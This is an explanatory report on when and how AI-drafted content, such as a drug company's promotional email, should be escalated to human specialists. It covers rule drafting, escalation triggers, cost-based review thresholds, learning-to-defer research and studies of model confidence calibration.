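### Finding out why specialists differ

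The two reviewers disagree about three of the six drafts, for a different reason each time. For the "three-month trial", the medical reviewer considers whether the new wording is misleading, while the regulatory reviewer considers whether it has changed at all. They understand the question differently, so the company needs to word the question more clearly. For "mild to moderate hypertension", they agree that someone must review the wording but disagree about who, so the company has to assign the question to one of them or send it to both.

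The medical and regulatory reviewers disagree about the missing placebo group. The medical reviewer thinks a doctor can't judge the 8 mmHg without it, and the regulatory reviewer thinks an accurate figure is enough. Somebody has to decide, because better wording can't settle the disagreement.

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built around the distinction between disagreeing about a rule's wording and disagreeing about how to treat a case. Students in two university courses used it to write rules on generative AI. They proposed cases, voted on whether to allow each one, and revised any rule that conflicted with the votes. One rule let students brainstorm with AI if the ideas ultimately came from the students. A participant then added a case that the rule seemed to forbid but that most voters would allow, and another participant rewrote the rule.

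Other students in the same courses wrote rules with a version of the tool that did not organise the work around cases. In one course, 14 of the 19 rules written with the full tool won majority support, compared with 7 of the 31 written with the simpler version. In the other course, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19. But when students from outside the courses rated the quality of the rules that had won majority support, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. The method seems to produce rules that have the support of the people bound by them, which is useful in a company where marketers have to apply the rule, but their support doesn't make the rules correct.

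Some disagreements will remain after discussion. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) offers a way to sort them. It separates disagreements that would change a patient's treatment from those that would not, and from cases where the record is unclear. An unclear record calls for more information, such as the full trial report. If a disagreement matters and persists, *Thomson* recommends bringing in a neutral expert, so that the person who argues longest doesn't win by default.

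*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes referring such disputes to a larger group of experts and, if necessary, settling them by majority vote. The researchers accept that reasonable experts sometimes disagree deeply. A vote gives the company an answer it can write down, but the company should also record the minority's reasons, because a later case may prove the minority right.

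### Drafting, testing and revising

The tutoring guide has a good format for a draft rule. Each entry contains a definition, clear examples, borderline cases that still qualify, similar cases that do not, and cases well outside the category. An entry for speed claims might define them as any statement about how soon the medicine works. "Fast" would be a clear example, and "results you'll see at the next appointment" would be a borderline case that still qualifies. "Fast registration for our webinar" looks similar but would not qualify, because it does not describe the medicine.

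People who did not write the rule should test it, because its writers remember what they meant. Goldfarb and colleagues did roughly this with standards for judging how AI systems report news. Senior experts explained how they judged particular answers, a small team turned the explanations into standards, and mostly different experts applied them. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, pairs of ratings from two experts scored between 0.69 and 0.83 for source quality on fresh material, and 0.72 for neutrality. This is respectable agreement for such questions, though the figures come from a company that builds these evaluations.

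*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI models interpret rules adapted from principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five models judged whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules. One of the five rules they disagreed about most required a reply to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control". But a rule can also produce agreement for the wrong reason. "Send every email to a physician" would produce perfect agreement because it treats every email the same.

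The researchers then had a model reword five other rules to reduce disagreement between 12 ways of reading them, such as a narrow reading and a broad one. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The new version required them not to "promote or condone" it. On 5,000 new conversations, the disagreement score fell from 0.265 to 0.027, where zero means all readings match.

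Most of the human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe clearly complies with the new version, while it is debatable whether the recipe discourages torture, so the rewording probably reduced disagreement partly by requiring less. He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its maker's intention. The drug company should therefore check whether the testers agree with each other and compare the test results with the specialists' original decisions.

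When the company makes an exception, it should keep the draft, the decision and the reason. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes cases as fixed points that give vague principles a meaning, but warns that a collection of cases doesn't show how to extend them to a new one. If the file records only that the company allowed "three-month trial", a reviewer can't tell whether "a trial lasting one season" is acceptable too. The file should also explain that the change was harmless because no doctor would judge the medicine differently, so that the next reviewer can apply the same test to the new wording. Once several exceptions share a reason, the company can add that reason to the rule.

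### What happened when experts wrote rules together

In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of specialists writing rules for AI, including rules on when to hand over to a human. They began by observing 19 online workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers ran over 15 weeks in early 2024. Nine mental health experts sorted examples of what users might tell a chatbot, then drafted and voted on rules for its replies.

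The experts found it easier to propose rules when they had example conversations to discuss. After discussing one that mentioned dark thoughts, they suggested that the chatbot should find out how severe the thoughts were and what support the person had. But they also spent a lot of time on wording, and without a model that followed their draft rules, they could not see what the rules would do. One expert worried that a good-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

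The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared document linked to a language model that follows the rules the group has written so far. Users can run the model on sample conversations, flag a bad reply and rewrite it together. The software suggests a rule that would have produced the better reply.

To test PolicyPad, the researchers recruited 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, and divided them into eight groups. Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the earlier workshops. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler tool, which had the same editor and model but no built-in conversations or suggestions. The researchers counted a statement as novel if it added something to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules and to principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. Of the statements written with PolicyPad, 40 (51.9%) were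 novel, compared with 10 (18.2%) of those written with the simpler tool.

Many of the novel statements concerned when to hand over to a specialist. One legal group wrote that the chatbot should always pass a conversation to a legal expert once it contains privileged information, meaning information the law protects from disclosure. The group noted that this may be the case when a user wants or needs to share confidential information. Another group would have the chatbot answer questions about what a user can do but leave questions about what they should do to a lawyer. A mental health group wanted a human therapist to take over once a conversation suggested a need for a specific treatment, such as exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress.

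The rule about confidential information, like FINRA's rule on options, has a trigger that a non-specialist can recognise. Almost anyone can notice a user saying "this is confidential", though it takes a lawyer to know whether the information is privileged. The distinction between "can" and "should" is also easy to apply, but it is less reliable, because a person who writes "Can I stop paying my rent?" probably wants advice.

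The evidence that PolicyPad produces better rules is weaker than the count of novel statements suggests. Experts from other groups rated the two sets of rules about equally on how well they covered important considerations and how much the experts agreed with them. The count also depended on judgement, because two members of the research team decided which statements were novel after three AI prompts had screened out those that were probably not new. The two members' initial agreement was only 0.41 (kappa). PolicyPad also differed from the simpler tool in several ways at once, so the study can't show which feature helped.

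Participants rarely challenged each other, and they accepted every rule the software suggested. One said they had accepted suggestions that "weren't necessarily dead on" because these gave the group ideas. Some of the novelty may therefore have come from the model. The lack of argument is also a good reason for the drug company to have its reviewers decide cases separately before they meet.

Nine of the twelve legal participants were still studying for a law degree, although the legal group averaged 5.6 years of practical experience. The rules were for chatbots talking to members of the public, who can describe their situation and answer questions. By contrast, a marketing email is one-way, and the manager can hold it for two days without leaving anyone in distress. Nobody deployed the rules, so it is unknown whether they would have sent the right conversations to a lawyer or therapist.

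### The parts of a complete rule

A complete escalation rule has seven parts: a trigger, a named specialist, a required action, instructions for the waiting period, a time limit, a person who may override the decision, and a record. "Pass the conversation to a legal expert" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which expert, how soon, or what to tell the user in the meantime.

Companies most easily forget to specify what happens while a request for approval is waiting for an answer. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, a request can end in approval, rejection or a timeout. After a timeout, the system either cancels the action or keeps holding it. The organisation chooses which, but it cannot treat silence as consent. Cancelling or holding is sensible for the blood-pressure email. For an urgent reply, such as the one about the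 missed dose, the rule needs to provide a substitute, for example an approved message that tells the patient how to reach a pharmacist.

The rule should name who can override a refusal, because a deadline will eventually conflict with one. If it names nobody, the most senior person present will probably decide, and that may be the head of marketing. Recording the decision lets the company find the precedent later.

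A test at IBM suggests that people overlook these parts. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a structured format for rules about what an AI application may write. Each entry describes a risk and lists what a reply may and cannot contain. Separate fields give the type of reply, such as a refusal, an answer with a disclaimer, or "ESCALATE_TO_HUMAN", and name an exception, a code that alerts other software when somebody breaks the rule.

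In the first of two trials, five people, including legal, cybersecurity and AI experts, discussed 102 ready-made policies. A sixth person, who had real authority in the organisation, decided which to approve. The group merged duplicates, regrouped related risks and reduced the set to 80. In the second trial, three legal experts wrote a policy from scratch. They understood the format easily, but copied the files into Word to edit them and track changes.

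Participants in both trials largely ignored the fields for the reply type and the exception. Baracaldo and colleagues conclude that software developers can easily add these later, which may be true of an error code. But choosing between refusing to answer and passing the question to a human is an escalation decision, and a developer has no better basis for making it than a marketing manager. The format's escalation option means only "transfer to human agent" and doesn't name a kind of specialist. With nine participants and no check on whether the finished policies were right, the trials mainly show that lawyers can work with a structured format if they are allowed to use Word.

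### Choosing a trigger

The trigger determines who has to notice what. Each kind tends to fail in its own way.

| Trigger | Example | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any draft about a prescription medicine | Sends harmless drafts along with risky ones, and misses subjects not on the list |
| Type of claim | Any claim about speed | Misses claims that a draft only implies |
| Audience | Any draft for patients | Misses a new claim sent to the usual audience |
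| Departure from approved text | Any changed claim | Sends harmless rewordings, and misses errors in the approved text itself |
| Reviewer disagreement | Two reviewers answer differently | Misses mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Failed automatic check | A dose differs from the record | Misses whatever the check doesn't measure |

Combining triggers can help if they miss different drafts. A departure trigger would catch "works from the first dose" even if nobody had listed claims about first doses. An audience trigger would catch an approved paragraph for doctors that a model had pasted unchanged into a patient leaflet. But more triggers mean more work, and two triggers that depend on the same manager may both fail when that manager is tired.

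*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that combines several automatic checks for a riskier kind of text. The system writes medication instructions for patients to read after a consultation, including patients with cognitive disabilities or low vision. It sends a text to a human reviewer before release if the text is too hard for the patient to read, contradicts the recorded dose, timing or route, or omits safety advice such as a warning about a known contraindication. For example, if the record lists one tablet in the morning and the text lists one at night, a reviewer has to resolve the contradiction.

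In this design, clinical experts check correctness and safety, accessibility specialists check whether the presentation suits the patient, and patients can report what they did not understand. The system records which check failed, which passage it flagged and which kind of reviewer must resolve it. If reviewers keep correcting the same problem, the people who run the system can change the model's instructions or the score at which a text counts as too hard to read.

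Jerry and colleagues have built the system but report no study with users, so nobody knows how many dangerous instructions it would miss. They treat the automatic scores only as warnings, because a text with a good readability score can still confuse a patient. The comparison with recorded data looks like the most reliable of the three checks because it uses a definite dose, but it can't help if the doctor recorded the wrong one.

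The drug company could apply this idea to its email. Someone would divide the approved sentence into four facts: the population, the trial length, the size of the effect and the comparison with placebo. The manager can then tick off each fact that appears in the draft, so an omission, such as the missing placebo group, leaves a blank on the list.

### A complete rule for the blood-pressure email

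The main trigger in the following rule is a departure from the approved text. The rule applies whenever a model has drafted or edited a promotional email about the medicine. Before the email goes to the usual review, the marketing manager compares its wording with the list of approved facts and follows the rule.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The wording adds or changes a claim about how well, how soon, for how long or in whom the medicine works, or it describes a benefit without the population, trial length, size of effect or placebo comparison. |
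| Specialist | The medical reviewer, who must be a physician or pharmacist and must not have drafted the email. If the population has changed, the regulatory reviewer must also decide. |
| Action | The medical reviewer finds the relevant result in the trial report, notes the page and what it shows, and accepts, replaces or rejects the wording. The regulatory reviewer does the same with the label. |
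| While waiting | Nobody sends the draft. Marketing may restore the approved sentence and continue with the usual review. |
| Time limit | Two working days, after which the question goes to a named deputy. After two more, the manager restores the approved sentence. |
| Override | Only the chief medical officer can overrule the medical reviewer, and only the head of regulatory affairs the regulatory reviewer. Both must give written reasons. |
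| Record | Both versions of the sentence, the trigger, each reviewer's name, decision and reason, the pages consulted, and the dates. |

The approved facts include no speed claim, so the draft goes to the medical reviewer, and the manager no longer has to judge whether "fast" is true. Suppose the medical reviewer finds that the investigators first measured blood pressure at week four. The reviewer then rejects "fast", notes the page, and restores the 8 mmHg figure, the trial length and the placebo comparison. The regulatory reviewer sees the draft because "mild" has disappeared, and restores the description of the population. In the UK, a doctor or pharmacist still has to certify the final email.

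The medical reviewer was also right about the placebo group under this rule. The "three-month trial" is a less clear case, because the trial length has changed but the claim arguably has not. The company can record it as a precedent that a rewording doesn't need escalation if it would not lead a doctor to judge the medicine differently.

A month later, the model lays out a new email that repeats the approved sentence word for word, with a picture of a stopwatch beside it. The manager checks the wording, finds all four facts and no new claim, and correctly concludes that the trigger doesn't apply. But a doctor glancing at the email will probably take the stopwatch to mean that the medicine works quickly. The rule failed because the thirty drafts used to write it contained only text, so nobody had considered whether a picture could imply a claim.

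One fix is to send every picture to the medical reviewer, but the reviewer would then spend hours looking at stethoscopes and smiling couples. Limiting the rule to pictures that "suggest a benefit" would reduce the load, but the manager would have to decide what a picture suggests, and may have chosen the stopwatch because it looked lively, without noticing that it suggested a benefit.

A better repair is for the company to add a second person's check to the trigger: "A colleague who has not read the brief looks at the pictures, headline and subject line and writes down what a doctor would conclude about the medicine from them. If those conclusions include anything not in the approved text, the draft goes to the medical reviewer." The colleague doesn't need medical training, and the check takes about a minute.

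The company should test the new clause on several pictures before adopting it. For the stopwatch, the colleague writes "works quickly", and the draft goes to the medical reviewer. For a stethoscope, they write "nothing in particular", and it doesn't. For a photograph of a woman running up a mountain, they write "you can exercise hard on this", which the trial may never have examined. For a clock showing eight in the morning, next to an approved instruction to take the tablet each morning, they write only what the approved text already states. The company keeps all four examples as precedents and runs the revised rule on the original thirty drafts to check whether it has changed any correct decisions.

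The clause will fail too, for example if the colleague is in a hurry and writes "nothing" every time. It also doesn't cover a video in which each frame is harmless but the pace implies speed. The company can deal with that when somebody proposes a video.

### Do detailed rules invite box-ticking?

A manager with seven parts to follow and forty variants to check may focus on completing the form and stop thinking about whether the email is misleading. Mittelstadt reports that people often treat codes as checklists, and one of the outside raters in Kuo and colleagues' study complained that the case-based rules were "a little too comprehensive" for students and instructors to keep track of. In the stopwatch example, the manager could follow the original rule perfectly and still pass a misleading email.

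But a vague principle can also produce box-ticking. If the only question is "Has a human reviewed this email?", the manager can tick the box after a ten-second skim. The detailed rule at least requires work that leaves evidence, because the medical reviewer has to write down when the investigators first measured blood pressure and which page of the report gives the result. A careless reviewer could copy the page number from last month's record, but a colleague could discover that by opening the report.

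The choice of questions therefore matters more than their number. A reviewer can easily answer yes to "Is the claim balanced?" without looking at the data, but has to look at it to answer "What happened to the placebo group's blood pressure?" The company should remove questions that always get the same answer, and merge clauses that catch the same drafts. The instructors in the *PolicyCraft* study similarly had to combine the students' overlapping rules.

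The most serious form of the objection is that staff will treat the absence of a trigger as proof that a draft is safe. No list of triggers can fully prevent this, but the company can reduce the risk by stating at the top of the rule that its purpose is to ensure no doctor comes away believing something about the medicine that the evidence does not support. It can also let anyone send a draft to the medical reviewer without citing a trigger. A manager who felt uneasy about the stopwatch could then have asked for a review, even though every box on the form was filled in correctly.

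## Where should the threshold be set?

The threshold for escalation is the level of risk above which a review is worth the cost of the specialist's time. A company that sends a physician every reworded sentence pays for many reviews that find no errors. But if it sends only alarming drafts, it will release errors a physician would have caught.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that an item contains a serious error, and L the loss if the company releases that error. Let c be the cost of a specialist review, and d the share of serious errors that the specialist catches.

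If the company releases the item without a review, its expected loss is p × L. If it escalates the item, it pays c and still loses L whenever the specialist misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Escalation is cheaper when

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Dividing both sides by d × L gives a threshold of c ÷ (d × L). The company should escalate an item if p is greater than this threshold.

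In an invented example, a review costs £60, a released error costs £20,000, and the specialist catches 60% of errors. The threshold is an error probability of 60 ÷ (0.6 × 20,000) = 0.5%, or one error in 200 items. This assumes that correcting a caught error costs nothing extra and that the specialist never spoils a correct draft.

Suppose the company produces 1,000 items a week, in three groups.

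| Group | Items | Chance of a serious error | Expected errors | Loss prevented per review | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | £12 | No |
| Doubtful | 90 | 1% | 0.9 | £120 | Yes |
| High-risk | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | £1,200 | Yes |

The company escalates 100 items, which contain 1.9 of the 2.8 expected errors. The specialist catches 60% of those, or 1.14, and misses 0.76. The routine group contains the other 0.9, so 1.66 errors are released in total. More than half of these come from the routine group because it has so many items, even though they are the safest. Reviewing the routine group would cost £54,000 a week and prevent only £10,800 of losses.

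About 98 of the 100 escalated items turn out to contain no serious error, but these false escalations don't mean the threshold is too low. If a released error costs £20,000 and a review costs £60, the company can afford up to 333 reviews for each error caught, and here it needs about 88 reviews.

### Higher stakes and scarce specialists

If a released error costs £2 million instead, the threshold falls to 0.005%, or one item in 20,000, and the company should escalate everything.

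| Policy | Errors caught | Errors released | Weekly cost if L is £20,000 | Weekly cost if L is £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 2.8 | £56,000 | £5,600,000 |
| Review 100 items | 1.14 | 1.66 | £39,200 | £3,326,000 |
| Review all 1,000 | 1.68 | 1.12 | £82,400 | £2,300,000 |

Even with every item reviewed, the company releases 1.12 errors a week. Lowering the threshold further can't reduce this number, so the company needs better drafts or a specialist who catches more errors.

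Suppose the company has too few specialists to follow the formula, and they can review only 40 items a week. If every review takes the same time, the company should choose the items with the largest p × d × L, which are the ten high-risk items and 30 of the doubtful ones. The specialists would then catch an average of 0.78 errors a week. If L is the same for every item, the company should send these 40 whether L is £20,000 or £2 million. But L still affects how many specialists the company should hire. At £2 million, a £60 review of even a routine item prevents £1,200 of expected losses.

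*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for waiting to the threshold, so the decision to escalate also depends on how many items are already in the queue. In a simple version of the model, where experts finish at most one item per period and no new ones arrive, an item that joins nine others adds ten times the waiting penalty of one that joins an empty queue. If thirty drafts are already waiting for the medical reviewer, it might not be worth the manager sending a draft that should be escalated when the queue is short.

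Specialists may also become less accurate as they review more. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as changing with workload and limits how much the system sends for review. In the invented example, suppose the specialist catches 60% of errors when reviewing 40 items a week but only 40% when reviewing 100. Reviewing all 100 would then catch 0.76 errors, slightly fewer than the 0.78 caught by reviewing the riskiest 40. Lowering the threshold can therefore let more errors through.

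### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Thresholds for uncertain cases long predate language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may refuse to classify an item. The system gives its most likely answer only if it is confident enough. A stricter threshold produces fewer errors but more refusals.

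*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a case with two possible answers, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for refusing to answer. The system should then answer only when its confidence is above 80%. This matches the basic rule if d is 1, meaning that whoever receives the refused item always gets it right. The paper also points out that the system doesn't need to distinguish 88% confidence from 96%, because both are above 80%.

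The person who receives the item may also be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a model accounts for the strengths and weaknesses of the person it passes cases to. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the prediction itself despite its low confidence. The paper also showed that the older approach is a special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every item.

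In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that if all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is for the model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Their method can also include a penalty for each time the model asks.

A company can apply this by using a different d for each combination of specialist and problem. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing a statistical error, and the pharmacist on duty catches only 2% of such errors. The threshold for sending it to that pharmacist is 60 ÷ (0.02 × 20,000) = 15%. The draft's 10% risk is below this threshold, so the pharmacist's review isn't worth its cost, and the company should send the draft to a statistician instead.

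Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a slightly different threshold for a small AI model that can hand its task to a larger one. The larger model answers from scratch, and its error rate is the same whether or not the small model would have been right. Once the small model has finished, it should escalate only if its chance of error exceeds the larger model's error rate plus c ÷ L. With the example's costs and a larger model that is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold would be 1.3%, and the doubtful group would no longer qualify for escalation.

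The right formula for a company depends on how its specialists review content. A medical reviewer who checks one claim against the trial report is unlikely to make a correct email wrong, so the basic rule fits. If the reviewer tends to rewrite the whole email, Shaikh's version probably fits better, because rewriting can introduce errors.

### One question instead of the whole item

Most work on deferral treats each item as a whole. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) instead let an AI assess every factor of a case and ask a human about only a few. For the blood-pressure email, this would mean asking the medical reviewer only whether the trial supports "fast".

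They tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity, and whether the evidence supports the claims. Three language models scored the papers on each aspect. They used all the AI scores, plus human judgements on a limited number of aspects, to predict the average score that each paper's human reviewers had given it.

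Their most successful rule ranks the aspects by the product of two quantities: the variation in human judgements that the AI's scores fail to explain, and how strongly that unexplained part predicts the final score. Under this rule, an AI that always scores originality one point too high does little harm, because a simple correction fixes the error. If the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for originality, a human has to judge that aspect.

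Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's scores were off by an average of about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. The average error was 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects and no AI scores, and 0.475 with the AI scores plus human judgements on just three aspects. For the other two models, the three-aspect error was within 0.013 of the error with all ten human judgements. The three aspects were always claims and evidence, originality, and significance. Choosing aspects by the predicted disagreement between AI and human gave clearly worse results.

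However, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from the original reviews, which also supplied the scores they were trying to predict. This probably made the results look better than they would be in use. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the average score of the others, judgements on three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using AI scores alone and adding all ten human judgements. This is good evidence that a few factors can contain most of the information in a review, at least in this field.

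The study by Tan and colleagues is weaker evidence that asking about fewer factors saves time. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer still has to read the paper. A medical reviewer can perhaps check "fast" by opening one page of the trial report. If that reduces the cost of the review from £60 to £15 and d stays at 0.6, the threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.125%, so the manager can ask about much smaller doubts. But a reviewer who sees only the word "fast" won't notice the missing placebo group or a picture of a stopwatch, so someone still has to judge the overall impression.

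### Can anyone know the chance of an error?

The company in the invented example knows that routine items have a 0.1% chance of a serious error, but real companies rarely know this chance so exactly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and that these are impossible to obtain in practice.

The company only needs to know which side of the threshold an item is on, so a rough estimate of the error rate is often enough. The specialist should review the doubtful group whether its true error rate is 0.6% or 6%. Showing that a group is below the threshold is harder. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of routine items contain a serious error, the company would have to check about 600 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. For the 0.005% threshold, which applies when an error costs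 £2 million, it would have to check about 60,000. Few companies could gather enough evidence to justify leaving routine items unreviewed at that threshold.

A company also learns little about the items it doesn't escalate. Saketos and colleagues explain that if a system wrongly rates some kind of answer as reliable early on, it stops sending those answers to experts and never receives the corrections that would change its estimate. Their solution is to assume that the model is about as inaccurate as the evidence allows, and to relax that assumption as reviews accumulate. A company could similarly escalate every item of a new kind until enough reviews had found nothing serious.

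In tests on medical exam questions, language models' stated confidence was too imprecise to separate the routine group from the doubtful one, though it might still identify some of the high-risk items. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' stated confidence with how often they were right on 2,000 questions. The average gap was about 14 percentage points for social and preventive medicine and 4 for questions about skin, and even 4 points is eight times the 0.5% threshold.

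The results for patient information are more worrying. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy, and the models gave 88% of their worst errors with high confidence. An alternative is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer, which *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found were generally a better guide than stated confidence. However, the study used questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas an email has no single answer whose probability could represent the whole text.

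These studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better. But a model also needs an appropriate threshold for acting on that estimate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict outcomes such as whether a loan application would be approved, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and had them choose whether to act on it or escalate. Some models tended to act once accuracy reached about 55%, while others still tended to escalate at over 90%. Neither model size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

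If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the correct threshold is 75%. Telling the models this ratio helped mainly when they could also reason at length. One model's share of correct decisions rose from 62% to 79%. Further training made its decisions almost perfect, but only when the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure, which was usually too high. A company can train a model to apply a threshold, but must still get the accuracy figure, p, from another source.

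*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The drug company could set different thresholds for dose instructions and claims about speed, based on what reviewers have found in each.

### Putting a price on harm

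Many people will find it distasteful to put a figure on a patient's injury, and any figure is hard to defend. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the threshold depends on the cost assigned to an error. The study examined systems that check online content for hate, violence and other risks, and measured the cost of an undetected error by the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so it was worthwhile only if the model was more likely than not to be wrong. This measure counts the harm to a child who sees a violent video only to the extent that it drives customers away.

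The reported savings also look too large. In a test where GPT-4o-mini made 150 errors, the calculated cost was $127 without any review and $38 with selective review. But reviewing even those 150 cases alone would have cost about $81. The published formula appears to count the benefit of each caught error twice. Counting it once gives a total of about $123 with selective review, a saving of only about $4.

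Doctors can set a threshold without assigning a monetary value to any outcome. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is a 10% chance of cancer, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. They also explain that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold, as a higher d does in the basic rule.

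The drug company could ask its medical director how many drafts a specialist should be willing to check to catch one serious error. If the answer is 1,000 and specialists catch 60% of errors, the threshold is a 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.6), or about 0.17%, chance that a draft contains a serious error. The medical director doesn't have to put a price on an injury, but at £60 a review, the answer implies that preventing a serious error is worth £60,000.

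The comparison with biopsies is imperfect because the patient bears both the discomfort of a biopsy and the danger of a missed cancer, whereas the drug company pays for the reviews and patients suffer much of the harm from errors. The company therefore has a motive to set the threshold too high. It would be sensible for someone not responsible for the marketing budget, such as the chief medical officer, to set it.

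The exact cost of an error often matters less than people fear. In the example with 1,000 items, the company should make the same decisions for any L between £10,000 and £100,000, so colleagues don't need to agree on whether an error costs £20,000 or £80,000.

Organisations should pay more attention to whether errors are independent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models AI incidents that trigger further incidents, and concludes that human involvement should change as the risk builds up. Repeated text creates a simpler version of the problem. If forty variants share one sentence, an error in it could cost £800,000 (40 × £20,000). If p is 0.1%, reviewing that sentence costs £60 and prevents £480 of expected losses, although no single variant would have justified the review.

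### Categories that always go to a specialist

A company can combine the threshold with a list of categories that it escalates regardless of the estimated risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for AI agents, which must escalate if their chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if it would exceed a spending limit. The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so a person would have to approve every email, but that person need not be a specialist.

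Fixed categories are most useful where errors are rare and severe, because past data contain too few examples to estimate p. Fewer than 4% of the reviews Tan and colleagues studied discussed ethics, so their rule never selected it. They recommend that whoever runs the review process choose such factors in advance and always have a human evaluate them. Doing so for ethics added one question per paper and barely changed prediction accuracy.

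For the drug company, the list might include dose instructions, statements about use in pregnancy, and any new safety claim. The formula can still show what it costs to review each category. Suppose 50 routine items a week contain dose instructions, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious error. If reviewing them costs £3,000 a week and catches an average of 0.03 errors, each error caught costs £100,000. That may be reasonable for a mistake that could kill someone, but would be hard to justify for a wrong conference date.

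The list of fixed categories should also be short. If specialists can review only 40 items a week and fixed categories take up 35 of those reviews, then in a week with ten high-risk items, five may get no review. Managers who have been blamed for an error will want to add a category, and few people have a reason to remove one.

Some categories are on the list because the law requires them to be. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) quotes a Canadian directive on automated decisions under which "the final decision must be made by a human". A UK drug company can't skip certification even if p × d × L is less than c. It can still use the formula to decide on reviews the law doesn't require, such as asking the medical reviewer about "fast" before the email reaches the signatory. If a late rejection would cost £2,000 in rework, an early question costs £15, and the reviewer would catch 60% of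 such problems, the manager should ask whenever the chance of rejection is above 1.25%.

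## Must a specialist see everything, or can software choose what to send?

A threshold is only useful if someone estimates an item's risk before a specialist reads it. For the blood-pressure email, the marketing manager does this, and may have forty variants to check and no training in what a 12-week trial can show. A company could avoid relying on the manager by sending every variant to a physician. It could also set the level of review by category, have software pick out the doubtful drafts, or limit how much AI text anyone may submit. Supporters of these approaches disagree mainly about how much there is to review, which errors software misses, and whether one model can catch another's mistakes.

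### Four positions

Supporters of full review want a qualified person to read every item, because some errors, such as the omission in Purolea's documents, are visible only to somebody who knows the subject. Holah adds that many review decisions have no single right answer, since rules differ between countries and acceptable risk varies with audience and market. Holah accepts the use of AI to check claims against references but wants people to make the final decision, which the industry code already requires for UK promotional material.

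Supporters of graded review sort items into risk tiers and give the riskiest the most human attention. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, argues that reviewing everything at the traditional speed uses up all the time that AI saved. A regulated firm that reviews nothing can't show that anyone exercised oversight.

AI screening could sort content more finely than tiers do. One email may repeat the approved text while another in the same tier adds the word "fast". Software that reads both could send only the second to a physician.

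Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions shouldn't judge content to decide what enters review. AI would introduce its own errors, and people would use up the time that the sorting was meant to save. Naito would instead limit how much text enters review. A company could extend this idea by limiting where AI text may be used, for example by allowing it in internal summaries but not in promotional emails.

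### Graded oversight without deployment data

Kang's proposal covers code that AI agents write in regulated firms such as banks. Fixed rules assign each task to one of three tiers based on four features: whether it affects a function that the regulator singles out for human oversight, how close it is to customers, whether the firm could undo it, and how sensitive the data are. For a change to the loan approval threshold, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code and approves the result before it goes live. For a new screen in a banking app, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. A change to internal logging goes live automatically, and the firm monitors it afterwards.

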